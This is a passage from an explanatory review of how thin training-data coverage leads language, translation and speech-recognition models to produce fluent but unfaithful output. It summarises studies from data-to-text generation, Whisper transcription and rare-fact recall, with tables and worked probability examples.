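2. A name should come next. The input contains "Taj", but no fine-tuning example did. The model gives "Taj" a probability of 0.15 and "Green" 0.50, because the restaurant Green Spirit appears in the training data. Greedy decoding picks "Green".
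3. "Green" is now part of the context. In training, "Spirit" always followed it, so "Spirit" gets a probability of 0.97.
4. At the cuisine, the same thing happens. "German" occurred in training and "Japanese" did not, so the model writes "German".

The result is "The restaurant Green Spirit serves German food." It is fluent and has the right form, but both values are wrong. Beam search would not help, because "Green Spirit" has a probability of 0.50 × 0.97 = 0.485, while no continuation that starts with "Taj" can exceed 0.15.

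This failure is hard to detect from fluency. On a sample from the standard test set, people rated the fluency of MASS's outputs at 4.77 out of 5 and the translation model's at 4.83. But even on that test set, about 25% of MASS's outputs missed at least one value, compared with 2% of the translation model's.

The two models had the same pretraining text and fine-tuning data, so coverage cannot explain the difference. The pretraining task can probably explain it, because a translation model has to carry names and numbers over from its input. Kale and Roy chose translation partly for that reason. The translation model got every phone number, postcode and price right, but it missed 4 of 10 cuisines and 6 of 20 counts, and in one output it wrote 135 restaurants instead of 15.

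In *SPOR*, Xu and Wang (2024) tested whether models copy from their input. They fine-tuned six models with LoRA, then replaced numbers or names in the test inputs with labels such as "Value A". A model that has learned to copy should write the label. On restaurant data, BART-large, an older pretrained model, omitted the label and wrote a known value instead in 58% of cases, and GPT-2-large did so in 48%. T5-large did so in only 1.4%, and two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, never did.

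On WebNLG, substitution was rare for all six models, and most errors were omissions of the label. The variety of the fine-tuning data may explain this. The restaurant data contained only 45 different combinations of attribute and value, few enough to memorise, while the WebNLG data contained 3,873 different triples. However, the larger models did not copy better on WebNLG. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B handled 78% to 79% of those inputs correctly, compared with 89% for T5-large.

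### Test sets with graded shares of unseen material

WebNLG's splits barely distinguish graphs with one new entity from graphs with many. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent built finer-grained tests from KELM, a collection of 15 million graphs from the Wikidata database, paired with texts written by a T5 model. They kept pairs whose graph and text had very similar numerical representations, removed graphs with more than six triples, and had annotators screen the rest as described earlier.

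This produced two English test sets. KELM-E graphs have familiar properties but some new entities. KELM-E+P graphs have both new entities and new properties, and make up the five bands of unseen ratio described earlier, with 146 to 361 graphs in each. Professional translators made Russian versions by correcting machine translations of the texts. The Russian WebNLG training data covers only nine categories, so the researchers also built Russian tests from the other seven and from new entities in familiar categories.

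One evaluation covered T5, multilingual versions of T5 and several specialised systems, all fine-tuned on WebNLG. Compared with the original WebNLG tests, BLEU fell by 5 to 20 points in English and by 31 to 45 in Russian. Models pretrained mainly on one language lost less than multilingual ones.

Part of this drop is due to style rather than unfamiliar content. The KELM texts came from a model rather than crowd workers, so their style differs from that of the WebNLG references, which lowers BLEU scores. The difference between languages is also hard to interpret because the original English test set already includes unseen categories while the Russian one has none, so the Russian models started from an easier baseline.

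Scores were lower on KELM-E+P than on KELM-E, as expected if new properties make the task harder. But larger graphs are harder to express in full, and only 13% of the KELM-E+P graphs contain a single triple, compared with about 90% in KELM-E. Graph size also distorts the comparison between bands, because the 90–100% band, where scores improved, contains nearly all of the 176 single-triple graphs in KELM-E+P.

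Model size also mattered. Among the multilingual models, the base version of mT5 beat the large version when less than 70% of the elements were unseen, and the large version did better above that. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent suggest that the smaller model had memorised familiar elements, and that memorisation helps less as those elements become rarer.

They also labelled errors by hand. Three of their nine labels were standard: addition, omission and unnecessary repetition. They added six more:

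- Entity distortion: a name or number is partly wrong.
- Property misunderstanding: for example, the text expresses "instance of" as "is a part of".
- Topic change: the wording would suit the property in another domain, but not in this one.
- Complex text: the output is correct but needlessly awkward.
- Garbage: the output is meaningless.
- Good: the output is correct and scored badly only because it paraphrases the reference.

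In a topic change, a model might write that a building "was born on" a date instead of "was built in" a year. This resembles the Green Spirit error, but here the model replaces the right phrase with a familiar one. The names and dates can all be correct, so a check that only looks for the input's values would miss the error. These errors were more frequent on the test sets with new properties or new categories.

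For each model and test set, Nikiforovskaya and Gardent examined only the five outputs with the lowest BLEU scores, a total of 120 in English and 200 in Russian, and one person labelled them all. The labels therefore describe errors in the models' worst outputs and cannot show how common each error is in normal output.

### Where large language models stand

More recent systems lose much less quality in new domains. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of systems on WebNLG inputs and on new Wikidata inputs. Inputs from each source came in factual, counterfactual and fictional versions. A factual input might give Barack Obama's birth year as 1961. The counterfactual version swaps in another real person, such as Lady Gaga, and the fictional version uses made-up names and values, such as Wonyer Lator,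 born in 4397. The table gives English ratings, from 1 to 7, for whether a text contains only information from its input. The first two columns of scores average over the three versions, and the last three average over the two sources.

| System | Main components | WebNLG | New Wikidata | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and Mixtral-8x7B with retrieval | 5.50 | 5.81 | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
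| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and Mistral-7B | 5.48 | 5.72 | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 5.38 | 5.24 | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 4.64 | 4.49 | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| RDFpyrealb | Hand-written rules | 5.47 | 5.00 | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules and fine-tuned T5 | 4.50 | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

On the new Wikidata inputs, the two systems that generated text mainly from hand-written rules lost 0.4 to 0.5 points. Among the other systems, two improved and two fell by about 0.15 points. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the language models had already been trained on the relevant Wikipedia text. If so, good pretraining coverage made up for the lack of fine-tuning coverage.

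The ratings are imprecise. On factual WebNLG inputs, the human-written references scored 5.05, lower than five of the seven systems tested there. Raters may have marked down awkward writing even when asked about content.

To test systems on less familiar subjects, Song, Soto Martinez and colleagues (*Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs*, 2025) wrote texts for 472 Wikidata graphs about airlines, chemicals, conferences, dancers, diseases, tournaments and statistics. The graphs use properties that are rare or absent in WebNLG and KELM. Fine-tuned systems with hundreds of millions of parameters had much lower BLEU scores than on WebNLG and often left out triples with specialised terms. Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), prompted with a few examples instead of fine-tuned, still performed well in English and Russian but not in Spanish.

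One graph contained six facts about magnesium oxide, including "magnesium oxide exposure" as an associated hazard. One fine-tuned system omitted this hazard and a chemical identifier. Another wrote that the compound "is a hazard to the body", which is not in the graph. The prompted model included all six facts.

This comparison favours the prompted models. Song and colleagues produced the English references by editing the output of their best prompting method, which gave that method's wording an advantage. The fine-tuned systems were also smaller, so it is impossible to tell whether they failed because of their size or their training method.

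Priyanka and colleagues found that newer prompted models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemma 4, omit and contradict fewer triples than a fine-tuned T5-large. But when people checked one fine-tuned and one prompted system on the same 110 graphs, they found a similar share of unfaithful outputs from each. The fine-tuned system omitted and corrupted facts, while the prompted one added unsupported elaboration. The language models used as judges detected omissions and contradictions but not elaboration, so automatic scores probably make prompted models look more faithful than they are. These results cover full test sets, not only unseen categories.

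### Counterfactual and fictional inputs

Fictional names appear in neither the pretraining data nor the fine-tuning data. For counterfactual inputs, the pretraining data may cover the entities well, but the input contradicts it. In the GEM ratings, all five systems that used a language model were rated as adding more unsupported content on both kinds of input than on factual ones, with scores 0.1 to 0.6 points lower. Raters might have marked texts down for being false, but the purely rule-based system's score fell by less than 0.1, which suggests that most of the drop reflects actual additions.

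The effect was smaller in a later test. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models facts of local interest from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia, along with counterfactual and fictional versions. A language model, Kimi K3, scored the texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and omissions also lowered the score. The average score was 0.05 lower for counterfactual inputs than for factual ones, and 0.03 lower for fictional inputs.

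Even this small difference may come from the judge. On a sample that people also scored, Kimi K3's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points on factual inputs and 0.16 on counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point gap is larger than the measured effect. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the counterfactual penalty was 0.18, but its scores agreed less well with the human ones.

The output language mattered far more. The three smallest models averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The two largest averaged 4.97 in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian.

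Kochelka and colleagues also had each model classify inputs as factual, counterfactual or fictional. Among small models, the judge found unsupported information in 12.8% of outputs for inputs the model labelled fictional, compared with 3.6% for inputs it labelled factual. This gap mostly reflects differences between models, so it is weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes invention. One of the three small models, Tiny Aya, labelled 78% of all inputs as fictional and so produced about four fifths of the outputs in that group. For the two largest models, the rate was 0.6% in both groups.

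Some individual errors did involve a clear conflict between the input and the model's prior knowledge. One input gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date, despite instructions to preserve every value. As in the Green Spirit example, the model replaced an unexpected value with a familiar one, but here the familiar value probably came from pretraining. Good coverage of a subject can therefore also make a model unfaithful to its input.

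## Translation and speech recognition: when the output stops following the input

Most of the data-to-text errors described so far changed or dropped part of the input. Translation models can also produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the input. One German-English model trained on medical text translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as a sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with kidney problems.

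Much of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2021 and comes from small models trained only on sentences paired with their translations, with no pretraining. This makes the effect of missing data easier to isolate, but the error rates don't apply to current language models, whose pretraining data spans far more domains.

### How fluency can take over from the source

A translation model predicts each token from the source sentence and the prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written. The prefix narrows the choice to words that would make fluent English, and the source should determine which of those words the model picks. If the model never trained on text like the source, its representation of the source may carry little usable information, and its predictions then depend almost entirely on the prefix.

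*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) gives an example that shows how this could happen. A model trained on medical text was given a line from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So hearken not to those who deny"), and translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." The steps below are a plausible reconstruction, and the odds are made up.

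1. There is no prefix yet, so the first words depend on the source alone. "Nicht" ("not") is common in every domain, and the model starts with "Do not".
2. Next comes a verb. Medicine leaflets often continue "Do not" with "drive", so suppose the prefix makes "drive" 20 times as likely as "listen".
3. The source should correct this. In a model with good coverage of "höre" ("listen"), the word might raise the odds of "listen" a thousandfold, and "listen" would win by 50 to 1. With poor coverage, it might only double them, and "drive" wins by 10 to 1.
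4. After "Do not drive", the stock phrase "or use machines" is nearly certain, whatever the rest of the source contains.

Real networks don't separate the two kinds of evidence this neatly. But if the account is right, unrelated output should be more common outside the training domain, and its tokens should depend less on the source.

### Training on one domain and testing on others

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the first prediction. They trained a neural model on 1.1 million German-English sentence pairs from medical documents. They then tested it on medical text and on four domains it had never seen, with 2,000 sentences from each. For comparison, they trained a statistical system of the older phrase-based kind, whose decoding procedure has to cover every part of the source. They also trained both systems on all five domains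 together. These are the BLEU scores:

| Test domain | Statistical, medical data only | Neural, medical data only | Statistical, all domains | Neural, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 58.4 | 61.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| Law | 19.8 | 25.3 | 58.3 | 62.3 |
| IT | 21.4 | 17.1 | 31.9 | 44.7 |
| Subtitles | 4.7 | 3.4 | 14.9 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 1.4 | 1.1 | 15.2 | 15.9 |

The effect of coverage is clearest for law, where the neural model's score on the same test sentences rose from 25 to 62 once the training data included legal text. The Koran and subtitles scored low even with coverage, so much of the gap between them and medical text must come from harder sentences or freer reference translations. Unknown words only partly explain the low scores. About 20% of the words in the IT test set never occurred in the medical data, slightly more than for subtitles and the Koran, yet IT scored much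 higher.

Averaged over the four unseen domains, the two medical systems had nearly the same BLEU score, 11.8 and 11.7, but they failed in different ways. One of the researchers rated 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. Müller and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent:

| Translation | Medical | Average of the unseen domains |
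|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Neural model | 2% | 35% |

In the unseen domains, 57% of the statistical system's translations were inadequate, compared with 84% of the neural model's. But the statistical system's failures were usually garbled, so a reader could tell that something was wrong. On the Koran, only 2% of its sentences were fluent, compared with 36% of the neural model's.

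Some errors began partway through a sentence. One source sentence compared Turkey's production with China's, and the neural model translated the comparison as "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug makers use these cells widely, so the phrase "Chinese hamster ovary" is common in medical text. The model kept the number from the source, then produced this phrase instead of translating the rest.

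The ratings came from one person. Nobody rated the model trained on all five domains, so comparisons of the ratings across domains don't account for differences in difficulty. Difficulty can't explain the contrast between the two systems, though, because both translated the same sentences.

Müller and colleagues also tried several remedies. The most successful, reconstruction, also trains the model to recover the source text from its own translation. The hallucination rate in the unseen domains fell from 35% to 29%, but with about 400 rated sentences per system, that difference could be due to chance. Another method, distillation, trained a new model on the first model's translations. It raised the average BLEU score in the unseen domains by 1.4 points, but the hallucination rate was still 33%.

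### Exposure bias and minimum risk training

In training, models continue from correct prefixes, but in use they continue from their own output, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. A model may therefore rely too heavily on its prefix, so that one early mistake makes the rest of the sentence diverge from the source.

Wang and Sennrich tested this explanation with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own translations. For each source sentence x, the model samples a few candidate translations, four in their experiment. A metric compares each candidate ỹ with the reference y and gives it a loss Δ, which is higher for worse translations. Training then reduces the expected loss:

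risk(x, y) = ∑ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum runs over the candidates, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Suppose an unrelated sentence has probability 0.7 and loss 0.9, and a decent translation has probability 0.3 and loss 0.2. The risk is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the risk falls to 0.41. Ordinary training never shows the model the unrelated sentence, so it can't directly lower that sentence's probability.

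The researchers used the data from Müller and colleagues and applied minimum risk training to models after ordinary training. Two native German speakers rated the output. In the unseen domains, the hallucination rate fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for another that used label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities. BLEU scores barely changed on medical text, the training domain, so a test on that domain alone would have shown no benefit.

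About four fifths of the hallucinations remained in both cases (29/35 and 26/33), which is only a rough estimate of the share that exposure bias doesn't explain. Some exposure bias may have remained after the second round of training, in which case it accounts for more than a fifth of the hallucinations. But minimum risk training also penalises unrelated translations directly, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with prefixes.

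To see how the errors arise, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that their models gave to each token of the correct translation and of a "distractor", a random medical sentence of the same length. In the unseen domains, the model with ordinary training preferred the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave both sentences about the same probabilities, so a model that starts badly can continue with almost no loss of probability. On medical sources, the correct translation had a much larger lead over the first few tokens, which makes a bad start less likely. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two sentences at later tokens.

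This also explains why hallucinations become more common with a wider beam in beam search. A wider beam keeps more partial translations, so one that is unrelated to the input is more likely to be kept despite a low early score and end up with the highest score. When the beam size increased from 1 to 4, the label-smoothed model's hallucination rate rose from 27% to 33%, even though its BLEU score improved from 10.6 to 11.2. At a beam size of 50, the hallucination rate reached 39% and BLEU fell to 9.4.

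### Measuring the influence of the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured directly how much each token depends on the source. Their method starts with the score of the model's top-ranked token and traces it back through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. The total stays constant, so the shares of all source and prefix tokens add up to one:

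R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

For the first token of a translation, R(source) is 1. It then tends to fall as the prefix grows.

The researchers trained English-French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. In models trained on more data, the source generally had a larger share of the influence on each prediction, and that influence was concentrated on fewer source tokens. When the researchers replaced the correct prefix with part of an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even if the false prefix was only one token long. It dropped least in a model that had received minimum risk training.

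These results fit the explanation that the prefix comes to dominate the model's predictions, but Voita and colleagues didn't test this across domains. They varied the total amount of training data, not the share of any domain, and they didn't check which outputs were hallucinations. A high source share doesn't guarantee a correct translation, since a model can depend on a source word and still translate it wrongly.

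### Memorised examples and mismatched training pairs

Hallucinations may also come from rare examples that a model has memorised, or from training pairs that are wrong. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt studied both causes on a German-English corpus of 160,000 sentence pairs in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021).

They trained ten models on different random subsets of the corpus to find memorised examples. An example's memorisation value is how much better the models translate it when it was in their training data than when it wasn't. The values were high for odd sentences such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which the reference translates as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

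They then added a common word to the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others. They counted a hallucination if at least one of 30 such words changed the translation almost completely. This happened for 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the others. The gap depended on how they measured memorisation. With BLEU, the counts were 42 and 2, but with exact matches to the reference, they were only 8 and 4.

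An underrepresented domain may supply many such rare examples, but Raunak and colleagues left open whether memorised and out-of-domain sentences are related. Their test also used slightly altered training sentences, so it shows that a model can fail on inputs very similar to an example it has learned, which is different from failing on a new domain.

For the second cause, they added 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the resulting training set, and tested the models on 21 sentences from the corpus that had supplied the mismatched text. A model without added noise never hallucinated on these sentences. The results depended on the pattern of the noise:

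- With random sources paired with random translations, the model hallucinated on 7 of the 21 sentences.
- With many different sources paired with the same few translations, it hallucinated on 9, and in 8 of those it copied a training translation word for word.
- With the same few sources paired with many different translations, it produced repetitive nonsense for 16. These 21 sources were themselves in the noisy training data.

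Scores on the ordinary test set stayed within about half a BLEU point of the clean model's, so that test did not reveal the damage. The experiment is informative about domains because the noise came from a different corpus than the clean data, and every example the model had from that corpus was wrong. If a small domain's data is also dirty, the effect of bad pairs may look like the effect of thin coverage in a comparison between domains.

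Later evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) found toxic hallucinations almost exclusively in languages with little training data. Some of these hallucinations exactly matched translations in the training corpora. A smaller model trained on a larger one's translations reproduced its toxic output, so this kind of training can pass on such errors.

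### Large multilingual translation models

Guerreiro and colleagues studied three M2M-100 models, with 418 million to 12 billion weights, on more than 100 language pairs. Meta had trained the models on 7.5 billion sentence pairs in 100 languages. Languages are a useful comparison for domains, though they aren't domains in the sense used here. Developers usually know how much training data each language had.

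All three models hallucinated in more than 10% of translations on average between English and low-resource languages, but far less often for languages with more data. The researchers detected unrelated translations partly by checking whether the source contributed extremely little to the output, so these rates are not independent evidence that hallucinations do not depend on the source.

Domain mattered much less. Guerreiro and colleagues compared medical text about COVID-19 with Wikipedia text in 18 translation directions and found that hallucinations were no more common in the medical text. The largest average increase for any model and resource level was 0.1 percentage points, and some rates fell by more than one point. They suggest that the training data already covered many domains, so medical text was not really new to these models. If so, the result doesn't contradict Müller and colleagues,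 who tested models on domains with no coverage at all.

SMaLL100, a smaller model, hallucinated less than the three M2M models. When translating from English, its average hallucination rate was 1.0%, compared with 3.2% to 6.2% for the M2M models. It was trained on an equal-sized sample from each language pair, which reduced the dominance of large languages. But it also had a much shallower decoder, which may have made it depend more on the source, so the lower rate can't be attributed to balanced data alone. The lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean that its translations were better.

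### Speech recognition: training hours and pauses

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, writes a transcript one token at a time from an encoded recording. Radford and colleagues trained it on about 680,000 hours of audio and compared its word error rate across languages (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

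The error rate roughly halved for every sixteenfold increase in a language's training hours. At that rate, a language with 10 hours would have about 5.6 times the error rate of one with 10,000 hours. The squared correlation between the logarithms of training hours and error rate was 0.83. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had error rates above this trend, perhaps because they differ so much from the Indo-European languages that dominate the data.

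Radford and colleagues also varied the amount of data while keeping the test sets fixed. The average error rate across languages fell from 92.4% with 3,405 hours in total to 36.4% with 54,486 hours. A further twelvefold increase in data lowered it only to 29.2%.

For translation from other languages into English, the squared correlation between translation quality and training hours was just 0.24, partly because the hours were mislabelled. Welsh appeared to have 9,000 hours of translation data, more than French or Spanish. Most of it was English audio with English captions that software had misidentified as Welsh, so the count of hours greatly overstated the coverage.

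The word error rate does not distinguish an added sentence from other wrong words, so these results concern accuracy rather than invention. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented phrases in *Careless Whisper*. In spring 2023, they ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper twice. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest formed a control group. The researchers checked by hand the cases where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words. This method misses inventions that were identical in both transcripts.

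Whisper invented text in its transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one, after "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", it added "Thank you for watching!", a phrase more typical of online videos than of clinical interviews. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up medical condition.

The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses are one likely reason, because a silent stretch gives the decoder nothing to transcribe. On average, 41% of a recording had no detectable speech for speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group. In a regression, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of an invention by about 28%, and ten extra words increase them by about 75%. Having aphasia increases the odds by another 44%, though this estimate is not statistically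 significant at the 5% level. Pauses therefore explain part of the difference between the groups, but it is unclear from these data whether they explain all of it.

More training hours wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of failure, since all the recordings were in English, the language best covered in Whisper's training data. The audio contained little information because nobody was speaking, so the model could generate fluent text from learned patterns instead.

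OpenAI's later updates seem to have helped. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still led to invented text in Whisper's transcripts. Systems from five competing companies produced none on the same recordings. That comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper had failed.

The problem also occurs with audio that contains no speech. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper hallucinated least with a beam size of 1, the same pattern as in translation. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of one set of recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination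 Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9% on a different set, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds.

Aparin and colleagues could separate hallucinating from non-hallucinating cases using the activations of Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the audio. By adjusting these activations, they reduced the hallucination rate to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The encoder's activations evidently contained usable information about hallucination that the decoder did not use, much as the language models described earlier contained some signal that a question had no answer. Whisper's errors also matter for other systems, because at least two other speech recognisers were trained on its transcripts, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

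### Translation by large language models

Language models fail differently from the older translation models. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues added small errors to English sentences and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to translate them. The models sometimes wrote in the wrong language, added text or declined to translate. Unlike the M2M models, they hallucinated more in languages with a moderate amount of data than in those with little.

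Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Tianjin University and Alibaba, reported much higher hallucination rates in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*. They tested 17 language models on translation from English into 11 languages. Rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to about 58%, except for one smaller model at 84%.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the test contains only sentences that had already caused a failure. Wu and colleagues built it in several steps:

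1. They drew about 4 million English sentences at random, 370,000 for each target language.
2. Four language models translated all of them, producing some 16 million translations.
3. Three other models judged the translations, and a translation stayed in the pool if at least two of them flagged it.
4. Professional linguists checked the flagged translations and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

That is about one translation in 3,000. A model with a rate of 33% failed on a third of the sentences that one of the original four models had failed on. In the full pool, the hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. On older tests of translation hallucination, leading models scored close to 0%.

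All 11 languages in the study are high-resource, so it can't show whether hallucinations vary with the amount of training data. The number of failures still varied widely, from 51 for Chinese to 1,025 for Portuguese. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this variation to similar languages, since models often wrote Spanish instead of Portuguese, or Chinese instead of Japanese. They counted any output in the wrong language as a hallucination, even if the translation was accurate. Wrong-language outputs made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's failures. For Qwen3-Max, 69% were additions. In one, the source mentioned getting a TV box, and the Chinese translation specified that the speaker bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

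*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the same English sentences rarely led to hallucinations in more than one target language. Of the 202 sentences that did so in Czech and the 186 in Russian, only 10 were the same. If unfamiliar English content were the main cause, the overlap should be much larger, which suggests that something besides the source text also plays a role. Depending on the language, between 58% and 86% of the hallucinations consisted of repeated text rather than plausible inventions.

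Two studies of question answering give conflicting evidence on whether language models hallucinate more in languages with less data. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in 30 European languages and found that answers departed from the supplied text more often in lower-resource languages. Up to 60% of the Icelandic answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, contained at least one such error. Larger models generally did better. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) also covered 30 languages but found no apparent correlation between a language's online presence and the share of hallucinated tokens.

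Thoresen and Smart tested faithfulness to a text, while the 2025 study tested how models answered open questions from memory. Both relied on trained classifiers to detect errors. The 2025 study had human labels for only five languages, all high-resource, so its detector is least well tested in the languages where thin coverage would matter most.

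## Rare facts and rare names: how accuracy changes with training frequency

Questions that a model must answer from memory are the most direct test of pretraining coverage, because the input does not contain the answer. They also let researchers measure coverage one fact at a time. A thinly covered domain consists largely of rare facts and rare names, so studies of single facts help explain the errors models make in such domains.

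### Counting the documents behind each fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on each question with the number of relevant documents in their pretraining data. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

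The count is rough. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something related, and the remaining 40% were no use. If those shares are similar for rare and common facts, the error changes every count by about the same factor, which matters little when the counts range from ten to 100,000.

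The largest model in the study was BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights. It answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were ten relevant training documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The trend also held for the GPT-Neo models and for a second set of questions, Natural Questions.

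The fame of the names did not explain the trend. Accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mentioned only the question's entity, or only the answer. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. A model can therefore be trained on many documents that mention a name and still lack a particular fact about it.

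Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions about rare facts are harder for some reason other than rarity, and found that they were no harder to understand. People who answered Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same pattern when given the right paragraph from Wikipedia. Rare facts could still be harder to memorise. Badhe and colleagues note, for instance, that tokenisers cut rare names into many small pieces, which gives the model a longer and less familiar string to learn.

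### Retraining a model without the documents

All of this evidence is correlational. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents, drew 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions. They trained a second model on the remaining documents.

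The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two differed little on questions that had few, because the first model already rarely answered those correctly. The causal evidence is therefore strongest for well-covered facts.

The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To address this, the researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training affects those questions too. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the corpus, would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The experiment also compares having the documents with having none and does not measure the effect of going from ten documents to 10,000, so the slope of ten points per tenfold increase is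 still only a correlation.

If that slope were causal, five times as much text would add about seven points. Combining different corpora may not help much more, because the same facts are rare in all of them. Across five corpora, including Wikipedia and C4, the rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

### Popularity as a stand-in for frequency

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They estimated how much the web discusses each subject from the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, a simpler measure that doesn't require access to the training data.

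None of the ten models tested had been fine-tuned for the task. The best, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. For almost every relation, accuracy tended to be higher for more popular subjects. This correlation was stronger in larger models, at about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights.

This part of the evidence is correlational. Page views measure what people read about today, and a subject can be popular even when the particular fact is not well documented. The measure is still practical, because a system can look up the popularity of a question's subject without knowing the answer.

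The two studies disagree about model size. Mallen and colleagues found that size helped very little on the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, where GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. They suspect that earlier studies saw larger benefits because their questions were mostly about popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts did improve steadily with size, but so slowly that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ weights to match people on Natural Questions. That projection assumes that developers would keep training models in the same way, but their methods have since changed.

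Neither study shows directly that rare facts cause more invention. Both counted any answer that didn't match the reference as wrong, and neither encouraged the models to decline when uncertain. The results show how often the models could recall a fact, but how often a model invents an answer also depends on what it does when it can't.

### How common answers displace the right one

A factual question combines a subject s and a relation r, such as a composer and "place of birth", and has an answer o. If a model has learned the fact, it assigns a high value to p(o | s, r), the probability of the answer given the subject and relation. If it has learned little about the subject, it can still have learned which answers are common for that relation. Its output then moves towards p(o | r), the probability of the answer given the relation alone.

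A simple formula illustrates the idea, though networks don't compute it explicitly:

p(o | s, r) ≈ n/(n + k) · f(o) + k/(n + k) · p(o | r)

Here n is the number of statements in the training data that give this fact for this subject, f(o) is the share of those statements that give the answer o, and k sets how much evidence is needed to outweigh the general pattern. Suppose k is 20 and a composer comes from Graz. In the training data, 10% of composers come from Vienna and 0.5% from Graz.

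- If the training data states the composer's birthplace once, Graz gets a probability of 5.2% and Vienna gets 9.5%. Greedy decoding picks Vienna.
- If it states the birthplace ten times, Graz gets 33.7% and Vienna gets 6.7%. The model answers correctly.

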